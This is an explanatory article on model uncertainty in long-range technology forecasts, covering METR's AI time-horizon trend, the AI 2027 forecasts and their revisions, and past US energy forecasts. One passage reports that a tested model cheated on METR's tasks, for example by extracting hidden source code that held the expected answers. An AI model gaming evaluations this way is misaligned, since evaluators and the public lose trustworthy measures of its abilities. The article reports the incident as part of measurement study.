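# Model uncertainty in long-range forecasts of transformative technology, and when it is a reason for inaction

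## What is model uncertainty, and how does it differ from parameter uncertainty?

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a forecast uses the right model of what drives the outcome. Every forecast relies on a model, which is a set of assumptions, written down or not, about which causes matter and how they combine. It can be a large computer program or an expert's hunch. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, count even a diagram of boxes and lines as a model.

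Parameter uncertainty, the narrower of the two, means not knowing the right values for the quantities in a model whose form you assume is correct. Someone who assumes that battery prices fall by a fixed percentage each year, but doesn't know whether it's 8% or 12%, has parameter uncertainty. Someone who doubts that prices will keep falling by a fixed percentage has model uncertainty, which modellers also call structural uncertainty.

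The difference matters most for forecasts made decades ahead, and above all for forecasts of transformative technologies, which would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments and companies have to decide whether to fund, restrict or prepare for such a technology years before anyone can check the forecasts. Some people conclude that no costly step should rest on such forecasts, while others conclude that ignorance is itself a reason for precaution. People have long had this dispute over both climate policy and AI policy.

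### Three ways to get a date wrong

Suppose a storage device will become commercially important once its capacity per dollar has doubled five more times. So far, that capacity has doubled about every two years. A forecaster who assumes that this pace will hold predicts that the device will become commercially important in 10 years.

She may be wrong by chance. A factory burns down, or a researcher stumbles on a better material, and the milestone comes a few years late or early even though she had the average pace right. Walker and colleagues call this variability, as opposed to the "epistemic" uncertainty that comes from imperfect knowledge and that research may reduce. They list technological breakthroughs among the sources of variability, but admit that it is often hard to tell which uncertainty further research could reduce. This matters for technology forecasts because a better model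 might have foreseen a breakthrough that looks like luck.

She may also have the wrong doubling time, even if her formula is right. The record is short and noisy, so the true figure could be 1.5 years or 2.6, which would put the milestone 7.5 or 13 years away.

The pace may instead slow. Past doublings may have used up the easy improvements, so that the next one takes two years and each later one takes about 74% longer than the one before. The milestone would then be about 40 years away. The past record looks the same whether or not the pace holds, so measuring the two-year figure more precisely would not reveal the coming slowdown.

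This last kind of error arises wherever the same data fit two mechanisms. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, gives the example of a job training programme whose participants find work more often than other people. Training may lead to employment, in which case the government should expand the programme. But people with good job prospects may simply be more likely to sign up, in which case expanding it would not raise employment. Kaptein objects that an analyst who finds the first mechanism 60% likely will usually proceed as if it were certain. He shows that this matters for a decision only when there is substantial doubt about which mechanism is right, the mechanisms imply quite different effects, and the loss from acting on the wrong effect is large.

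DICE, a well-known climate economics model that links economic growth to warming, has both kinds of uncertainty, and Cai (2025) uses it in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* to tell them apart. How much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles is a parameter, with a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. But the 2023 version of DICE also changed the model's structure, which a better estimate of an old parameter could not have done. It replaced the whole climate component of the 2016 version with one that has four reservoirs of carbon instead of three.

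### What an error band measures

Forecasters often express parameter uncertainty through a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the same formula many times with randomly chosen inputs. For the storage device, the forecaster replaces the single doubling time of two years with a bell curve centred on two, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.6 years. A computer draws a value from that curve, multiplies it by five and records the answer, and it repeats this ten thousand times. The forecaster then cuts off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the answers and reports a 90% band from about 5 to about 15 years. She can also include chance variation by adding random good and bad years to each run.

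All ten thousand runs used the same rule, five times the doubling time, so none of them includes a slowdown. The band therefore shows how far off the date could be if the pace holds. A million draws would smooth the band's edges without making that assumption any more likely to be true. The results have a standard deviation of 3 years, so an arrival in 40 years lies ten standard deviations above the average. The simulation alone makes such a late arrival look practically impossible, but running out of easy improvements would be enough to cause it.

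According to Walker and colleagues, a purely statistical treatment of uncertainty assumes that the relationships in the model describe the real system reasonably well, and that the data used to tune the model are representative of the circumstances in which people will apply it. They argue that when either assumption fails, deeper forms of uncertainty deserve more of the analyst's attention than statistical uncertainty.

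In practice, statistical uncertainty tends to get the most attention. Climate policy modellers rely mainly on scenario and sensitivity analyses, which mostly vary parameters, according to *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (Burton, Nijsse and Salter, 2025). One such analysis, by the International Energy Agency, suggested that emissions in 2030 could be 1.6% above or below the projection. Burton and colleagues varied many more inputs over wide ranges, including construction times, fuel prices and how quickly technologies get cheaper, and found far more uncertainty about the shift to clean electricity than studies commonly show.

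Even their wider range comes from a single model, in which investors choose between power plants by comparing lifetime costs. In other models investors maximise profit, which would probably make wind and solar look less attractive, and Burton and colleagues say that readers should keep such differences in mind. The usual way to test a model's structure is to compare it with models that are structured differently, but this is difficult because the models work at different scales and treat investment decisions differently.

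### How much of the spread comes from the choice of model

Suppose that the forecaster takes both accounts of the storage device seriously. Under model A, the steady pace, the milestone is 10 years away with a standard deviation of 3. Under model B, the slowdown, it is 40 years away with a standard deviation of 10. She gives each model a weight of one half. (Whether anyone can justify such weights is a separate problem.) The law of total variance then splits her overall uncertainty into two parts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and with *T* for the number of years and *M* for the model, the law is:

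Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *M*)] + Var(E[*T* | *M*])

The total variance equals the average variance within the models plus the variance between the models' averages. The variances within the models are 9 and 100, which average 54.5. The models' averages are 10 and 40, each 15 years from their midpoint of 25, so the variance between them is 15 squared, or 225. The total is 279.5, and 225 of that, about 80%, comes from not knowing which model is right.

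Better measurement would therefore reduce the forecaster's uncertainty very little. If she could remove every error inside the two models, so that each gave an exact date, her overall standard deviation would fall only from 16.7 years to 15. Giving one model more weight also helps less than one might expect. With 90% of the weight on model A, the average date moves to 13 years, but the standard deviation is still about 10 years, more than three times what she would report if she used model A alone.

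The combined average of twenty-five years may also mislead, because it is not a likely date under either model. If both spreads are bell curves, the chance that the milestone arrives within five years of that date is only about 7%.

The choice between A and B can also be treated as one more parameter. A larger model could include a slowdown factor, set to 1 for a steady pace and to 1.74 for model B, and the computer could draw that factor at random as well. The line between parameter and model uncertainty therefore depends partly on how the model is written. A borderline case in Cai's review is the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal to add a steep extra term to the equation for climate damage in DICE, so that 6 °C of warming would destroy half of economic output. Cai discusses this among the uncertain parameters, though adding a term changes the form of the equation.

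But turning models into parameters has drawbacks. A record of steady doublings contains no information about a slowdown that hasn't started, so the forecaster needs another source for the new parameter's range. Walker and colleagues warn that a model with many parameters can fit past data well and still give less certain predictions than a simpler one, because the data can't determine all the parameters precisely. This approach also works only for alternatives that somebody has already thought of.

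The variance sum has the same gap. It covers only the models on the forecaster's list, while model uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues define it, includes the possibility that no model on the list is adequate. Suppose that next year a colleague proposes model C, which puts the milestone 100 years away with a standard deviation of 30, and the forecaster gives it a weight of 10%, taken equally from A and B. Her overall standard deviation rises from 16.7 years to 29, although the actual date of the milestone hasn't changed. A missing model could just as well put the milestone about 25 years away and narrow the spread, and she can't know in advance which it will be. If she gives any weight to a model in which the device never reaches the milestone, the average number of years becomes infinite and the variance sum can't be calculated.

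### When nobody can set the odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three situations. With a fair die, anyone can work out the odds by reasoning. With fire insurance, nobody can reason out the odds for a particular building, but insurers can count how often similar buildings burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because there are too few comparable cases to count. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A technology without precedent looks much like the factory decision, but with even fewer comparable cases.

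Knight thought the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was a matter of degree, since nothing is so unusual that it resembles nothing else, though his distinction is often taken to be sharper. He also insisted that the manufacturer does form a probability, along with an opinion about how far to trust it. When someone faces a single isolated decision, Knight held, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. His distinction therefore doesn't establish that people should refrain from acting when they cannot calculate the odds.

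The term now common in policy analysis is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, apply it to situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that relates the main driving forces to one another, the probabilities of the key variables, and how to value the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so if one adviser is sure of model A and another is sure of model B, the government that employs them faces deep uncertainty even though neither adviser is uncertain. Two people who agree on when a technology will arrive may still face deep uncertainty because they disagree about whether its arrival would be good.

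Researchers disagree about how far probabilities can help in such a situation. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel place doubt about a model's structure among the uncertainties that analysts cannot treat probabilistically. They quote an older remark by Quade that stochastic uncertainties, those with known odds, are "among the least of our worries". Taken strictly, their classification rules out the forecaster's half-and-half weights. Kaptein, by contrast, wants analysts to put probabilities on rival structures and weight their decisions accordingly.

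The classification in *Defining Uncertainty* leaves room for both views, because it treats where a doubt arises and how deep it goes as separate matters. A doubt can arise in the framing of the problem, in the model, in the input data or in the parameters. Its depth runs along a scale from complete knowledge, which nobody attains, to total ignorance, where people don't know what they don't know. The storage device can illustrate the steps in between:

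- **Statistical uncertainty:** the forecaster can describe her doubt with odds, as she did for the doubling time.
- **Scenario uncertainty:** she can list a steady pace and a slowdown as possibilities but cannot say how likely each is.
- **Recognised ignorance:** she knows that she doesn't understand what has been driving the doublings, so that even her list of possibilities has a weak basis.

In this scheme, uncertainty about a model's form can belong to any of these levels. Walker and colleagues allow that it can be merely statistical if someone can describe the likely error in statistical terms. Model uncertainty is therefore not the same as deep uncertainty, although the two tend to occur together over long horizons.

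### Why long horizons shift the weight to models

The choice between model A and model B hardly matters over the next couple of years, since both put the next doubling two years away, but their forecasts diverge later. The table below shows both models' forecasts for all five doublings, with equal weights and each model's standard deviation kept at the same fraction of its average as before (30% for A, 25% for B).

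| Doubling | Years from now, model A | Years from now, model B | Share of variance due to the choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 2nd | 4 | 5.5 | 25% |
| 3rd | 6 | 11.5 | 57% |
| 4th | 8 | 22 | 73% |
| 5th | 10 | 40 | 80% |

The numbers are invented but the pattern is common. Modellers tune rival models to the same history, so the models agree near the data and drift apart with distance from it. Parameter errors grow with distance as well, but here the disagreement between the models grows faster. (It needn't always. Two models that assume the same physical ceiling may come back together as the technology approaches it.)

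A long horizon also gives causes that no current model includes time to emerge. Lempert and colleagues warn that the long-term future may be dominated by factors very different from today's driving forces and hard to imagine from present experience. A forecaster cannot account for such a factor by widening a parameter's range, because her model has no parameter for it.

Long-range forecasters also get little chance to test their methods. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right and can discard methods that keep failing, but someone forecasting a milestone that no technology has reached gets a single result, perhaps decades later. A transformative technology is even harder to forecast because it would change the economy and the way research is done, which are the conditions that produced the historical record. Forecasts of advanced AI have all of these difficulties.

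### Caution about a technology and caution about restricting it

People who say "We don't know enough, so we should be careful" may want to hold back a technology until people understand it better, or to hold back a law against it until the case for the law is stronger. Two people who disagree in this way may accept the same forecasts and be equally unsure of the models behind them.

Each of them may also describe the advice as doing nothing, but the effect of doing nothing depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody makes a decision. In many countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so the medicine stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. Most software needs no such approval, so a new program spreads if the authorities do nothing. Keeping to the default therefore blocks the technology in the first case and lets it through in the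 second, and it need not be the safer course in either. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, observe that people facing uncertainty often do nothing or take steps that worsen the long-term outlook.

The precautionary principle, which concerns activities that might cause harm, is a form of caution about technology. Walker and colleagues point out that it leaves open how much certainty a government needs before it curtails or bans an activity, who bears the burden of proof, and who runs the risk of a wrong decision. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by contrast, justifies caution about policy by the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It argues that explaining a restriction matters even more when the restriction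 is costly and the costs fall unevenly.

The essay's example is a restriction on open releases, in which developers publish AI models for anyone to download. The restriction would immediately burden companies and users who benefit from open models, for the sake of a risk that the essay calls speculative. If a government without such a restriction does nothing, the releases continue, but if a developer with a finished model on its own servers does nothing, the model stays there.

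## How much do forecasts of advanced AI move when the model changes?

Several recent forecasts of advanced AI start from the same graph, produced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives each system a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which ones it completes. It also pays skilled people to do many of the tasks and uses their times to measure difficulty. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve gives the system an even chance of success. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that this is not how long a system can work unattended. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because a computer has to be able to mark them.

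The horizons of the best AI systems have grown roughly exponentially. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the fit begins. In a January update of its task suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for that since 2023 and 89 days for that since 2024. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so this calculation assumes that the best system has a horizon of exactly 16 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would then take about 3.4 doublings, or about 660, 440 or 300 days. Counted from May 2026, when METR added the 16-hour warning to its page, the month-long horizon would arrive in March 2028, July 2027 or March 2027. For a working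 year, the slowest and fastest fits give dates about two years apart.

Choosing between the three fits seems to involve model uncertainty as well as parameter uncertainty, even though they use the same formula with different doubling times. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate, the starting year would matter only through noise. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2019, calculated on its older task suite, is 162 to 223 days, while its interval since 2023, calculated on the newer suite, is 107 to 161 days. Anyone who uses the 89-day figure is assuming that the trend changed around 2024 and that the change will last.

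In *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo leans towards a different explanation, that the fast doublings are real but temporary. His reason is that companies began to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in 2024, and they can't keep expanding it at the same pace once it takes up most of their computing power for training. So choosing between a doubling time of 196 days and one of 89 days is partly a choice between two explanations of what drives progress.

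### What goes into each point on the graph

METR (2026), a note by one of the original research's main authors, says that many people overstate how precise time horizon measurements are. The trend depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although METR compared largely the same models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

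The horizon also depends on a statistical model. For each AI system, METR assumes that the probability of success on a task follows a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, a capable system should almost never fail a very short task. Real systems occasionally do, and a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises *h*.

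In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. This lowered its estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about seven hours. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower recent horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The biggest uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and is often a factor of two in either direction.

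Even a factor-of-two error moves a forecast date by only about three to six months, because it equals one doubling. An error that affects all systems equally would leave the doubling time unchanged.

A larger problem came up in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, METR's normal practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. The highest and lowest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than 400 days of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates and about two and a half years at the slowest. METR considered none of the figures robust,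 and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Even with perfect measurements, each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best systems crossed the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in that period may come from using human time as the scale. The later rise from one hour to 12 was also fast, and it lies outside that range.

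### A curve that reaches infinity

METR fits an exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. Without one, small differences in the data can put the fitted curve's ceiling almost anywhere.

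The AI Futures Project chose a steeper curve for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI systems surpass people at nearly everything within a few years. The accompanying forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a leading company's best programmers much faster and in many copies. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

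Let the first doubling take *T*₀ months and let each later one take a fraction α less time than its predecessor. The doublings then take *T*₀, *T*₀(1 − α), *T*₀(1 − α)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and its first *n* terms add up to:

*T*(*n*) = *T*₀ × [1 − (1 − α)^*n*] / α

As *n* grows, (1 − α)^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds *T*₀/α. With the forecasters' central values of 4.5 months and 10%, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is January 2029 if counting starts in April 2025. The formula gives no meaningful answer for any later date.

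The time until the horizon becomes infinite, *T*₀/α, does not depend on the starting horizon. The forecasters started with an 80% horizon (the length of task that a system completes four times out of five) of 15 minutes, but if they had started with 15 nanoseconds, the horizon would still have become infinite after 45 months. That time changes a great deal with α, from 90 months at 5% to 30 months at 15%, yet the original model fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run. A later version let α vary. When α is zero, the rule gives METR's exponential, and when α is −0.74, it gives the slowdown imagined earlier for the storage device.

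The curve also changes how much other disagreements matter. Two of the forecasters differed over how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need at 80% reliability. One thought 1.5 months would be enough, and the other wanted 10 years. Starting from 15 minutes, those thresholds are about 10 and 16 doublings away. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the thresholds are 45 and 73 months away, so the disagreement is worth more than two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they are 29 and 37 months away, and an 80-fold difference in the requirement shifts the date by only eight months. (These sums leave out a further acceleration that the forecasters built in for AI's help with AI research.)

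They had three main reasons for expecting superexponential growth. Moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to take fewer new skills than moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length should, in some sense, have an unlimited horizon. The trend had also recently sped up.

The forecasters acknowledged a problem with the second reason. METR scores whether a system succeeds at a task, without comparing it with a person on the same task. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI could beat everyone at every length and still have a finite horizon. A recent acceleration is evidence for any curve that bends upwards, and most such curves never reach infinity.

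### Six curves through the same data

A physicist who examined the model's code in 2025 tested how well the data could distinguish between possible growth curves. The first test compared two curves, each with three adjustable parameters. One followed the superexponential rule, with α fitted at about 8.4%. In the other, the growth rate rose slowly and steadily. Both fit the 11 data points METR had then about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

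The critic then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them. The table shows when a superhuman coder would arrive on each curve under the two forecasters' requirements.

| Assumption about the time horizon | If 1.5 months is enough | If 10 years is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up AI research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
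| The pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The growth rate rises slowly | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The evidence from 2026 counts most clearly against the forecasts at the top of the table. No superhuman coder had appeared by mid-2026, and METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The first curve was therefore wrong, and the second was wrong about the earlier of its two dates.

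The average pace since 2019 now looks too slow, at least for the 50% horizon. At that pace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would have grown to about three and a half hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the lowest alternative in its March post was just over five. The critic's curves, however, concern the 80% horizon, which grew less, from about 15 minutes to about 70. The average pace since 2019 would have taken it to about 50. Those two measurements also come from different versions of the task suite, so they are only weak evidence against that pace.

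The levelling-off curve has lost some support because no levelling off has appeared. But Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still far below the 10-hour ceiling. The critic picked that ceiling arbitrarily, so someone who expects a plateau can place it higher.

The critic also objected to how the model handled AI's contribution to AI research. The model's equation, run backwards, implied that help from AI made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated the speedup at between 3% and 30%. A second version of the forecast was supposed to build on a curve fitted to a test of research engineering, but it used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement.

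Two of the authors replied that they would correct several mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the model, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid the critic $500. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and put the chance of one by the end of that year above 10% even without superexponential growth. They thought the critic's gentler curve was less plausible than theirs because each further doubling should become easier once tasks are very long. For example, they thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

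The critic and the authors disagreed mainly about whether to model important causes that have little data. The critic preferred a simple curve, arguing that 11 data points can't support a model with many parameters. The authors answered that nobody could yet test every part of such a model, but that leaving out a major cause would not make it better. They called their forecast the "least bad" available.

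The forecasters are right that a simple curve has assumptions too. A constant doubling time assumes either that AI won't speed up AI research more than it already does, or that something else will slow down by the same amount. But including a cause in a model doesn't show how strong it is. Where the forecasters had to guess, the model calculated what followed from their guesses, so agreement between its output and their expectations was not independent support for either.

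### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, and the group says improvements in modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

With the central parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the old superexponential model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The project attributes about one of the five years to revised parameter values, mostly for the time horizon, another to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and about two to a smaller boost from AI before it can fully automate coding. The old model omitted that research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, and a bug exaggerated the boost. The last year comes from counting the computing power that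 experiments need, which the old model also omitted. So about three of the five years came from causes that the old model left out or handled wrongly, and no interval calculated from its parameters would have covered them.

The shape of the growth curve remained just as important. The group's new model used a slightly different milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Kokotajlo reported that switching from superexponential to exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delayed its forecast arrival by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of about four months gave a date of 2030.

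Both forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, but also because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an automated coder from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model, moving its December 2028 forecast to 2030, and thought that later events had supported it. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range in both directions. Both distrusted the model, but only Lifland thought its errors were more likely to make the forecast too early than too late.

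Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had performed well, but METR's change of task suite also contributed, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, that reduction alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

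By August the group was looking for alternatives to the time-horizon method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described "huge weaknesses" in it, because it was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder and because people strongly disagreed about superexponential growth. The update added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

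A bigger change followed in November, after METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

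Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. This is a later milestone, at which a company would no longer want human researchers. Before the report, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, an earlier forecast than his colleagues'. In December 2025 the group had moved its dates later, largely because it reduced the boost it assumed from AI before full automation. Eleven months later it moved them earlier because a measurement of that boost came out higher than expected.

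That measurement is weak support for such a large revision. Infobae reports that, in the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check it. METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But further automation could speed up progress more than the estimate implies.

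The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi accepts that a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance below 50%, and points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates dramatically.

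In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the inference from test results to real work. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than the extrapolations imply. By his account, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts. His article uses little or no data from Anthropic, so the two sets of findings could both be accurate for the companies they describe.

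METR's own tests show a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the graph in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If research depends heavily on the judgement needed to design such tests, extrapolating from coding tasks will give too early a date even if the curve is right.

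### Forecasts that don't use the time horizon

Two other methods don't use METR's tasks. One estimates how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when developers will have that much. The other extrapolates AI companies' revenue growth to estimate when their revenue will rival the world economy. The dates in the table come from the AI Futures Project's review of both methods.

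| | Brain-based compute estimates | Revenue extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster extends | Computing power, and in later versions the efficiency of software | Revenue of leading AI companies, about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually |
| Threshold | The computing power needed to run, or in later versions to train, something like a human brain | About $100 trillion a year |
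| Dates | 2010, later revised to 2040 (Moravec); late 2020s (Kurzweil, Legg); 2050 (Cotra); 2040 (Davidson) | End of 2031 |
| Main doubt about the model | The brain may be a poor guide to what AI needs | Every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off |

The brain-based estimates show that new data can matter as much as a new model. Davidson's version gave 2040 with his original settings. Computing power and software then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The revenue method is even more sensitive to its growth rate. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $100 trillion in a little over 12 years instead of six.

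The 2031 date from the revenue method is close to several of the dates from the time-horizon method, but this agreement is only modest support for them. Both methods extrapolate from the same few years of exceptionally heavy investment in AI, and both would probably fail if that investment stopped.

Forecasts differ more when their methods have less in common. In a review of earlier forecasts, the research group Epoch found that models built on the causes of AI progress gave earlier dates than models based on how often comparable events have happened. Epoch cites a median of 2052 for Cotra's brain-based model and a median later than 2100 for a model based on comparable events.

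Some of the spread between published forecasts comes from different definitions of advanced AI, not from different models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites a single survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

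## How large have errors in long-range technology forecasts been, and what caused them?

Many older long-range forecasts can now be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Ascher (1978), in *Forecasting*, examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, and found that accuracy depended more on core assumptions than on how sophisticated the method was. Forecasters often kept using assumptions that newer evidence had undermined, a habit he called "assumption drag". For example, a more elaborate population model does not correct the error from an outdated birth rate.

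In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) give an example from the 1980s. An international research institute had spent several years and millions of dollars modeling the world's energy future. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced the results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's input assumptions, so the model had added very little to those assumptions.

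Mistaken assumptions also cause some of the error in short-range forecasts. In *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) calculated that correcting every mistaken assumption behind annual forecasts of German economic output would have cut the typical error from 1.52% to 1.13%.

An outdated assumption can be a wrong parameter, like the old birth rate, or a wrong model, like the belief that energy use must grow in step with the economy. American energy forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s help distinguish the two, because one forecast got important inputs right and was still far off.

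### Energy forecasts for the year 2000

Forecasters of that period often chose the year 2000 as their end point. The United States used 103 exajoules of primary energy that year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The table compares that figure with four of the forecasts that Craig and colleagues discuss.

| Forecast | Published | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
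| US government | 1972 | 201 | 95% too high |
| US government, revised | 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

The Department of Energy collected dozens of such forecasts in 1979, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Almost every forecaster had considered a figure that low implausible, so their uncertainty ranges were wrong as well as their central estimates.

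The 1972 forecast assumed that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. It actually grew by a little over 1% a year. Energy use had risen in step with economic output for several decades, but it stopped doing so after the oil embargo of 1973, as Americans began to use energy more efficiently. The forecasters had measured the past growth rate well enough, so the error was more than a poorly estimated parameter, and more data from before 1973 would only have made them more confident.

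The 1979 forecast came from a more complex economic model, six years after the embargo. Hudson and Jorgenson expected oil to cost about $25 a barrel in 2000 and electricity about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and both prices were about right. Their forecast of energy use was still more than 60% too high. Other researchers later found that models of this type could produce the correct figure for 2000 only if given energy prices several times higher than the real ones, so the fault probably lay in the model. The researchers attributed the problem to the models not letting technology respond to economic conditions.

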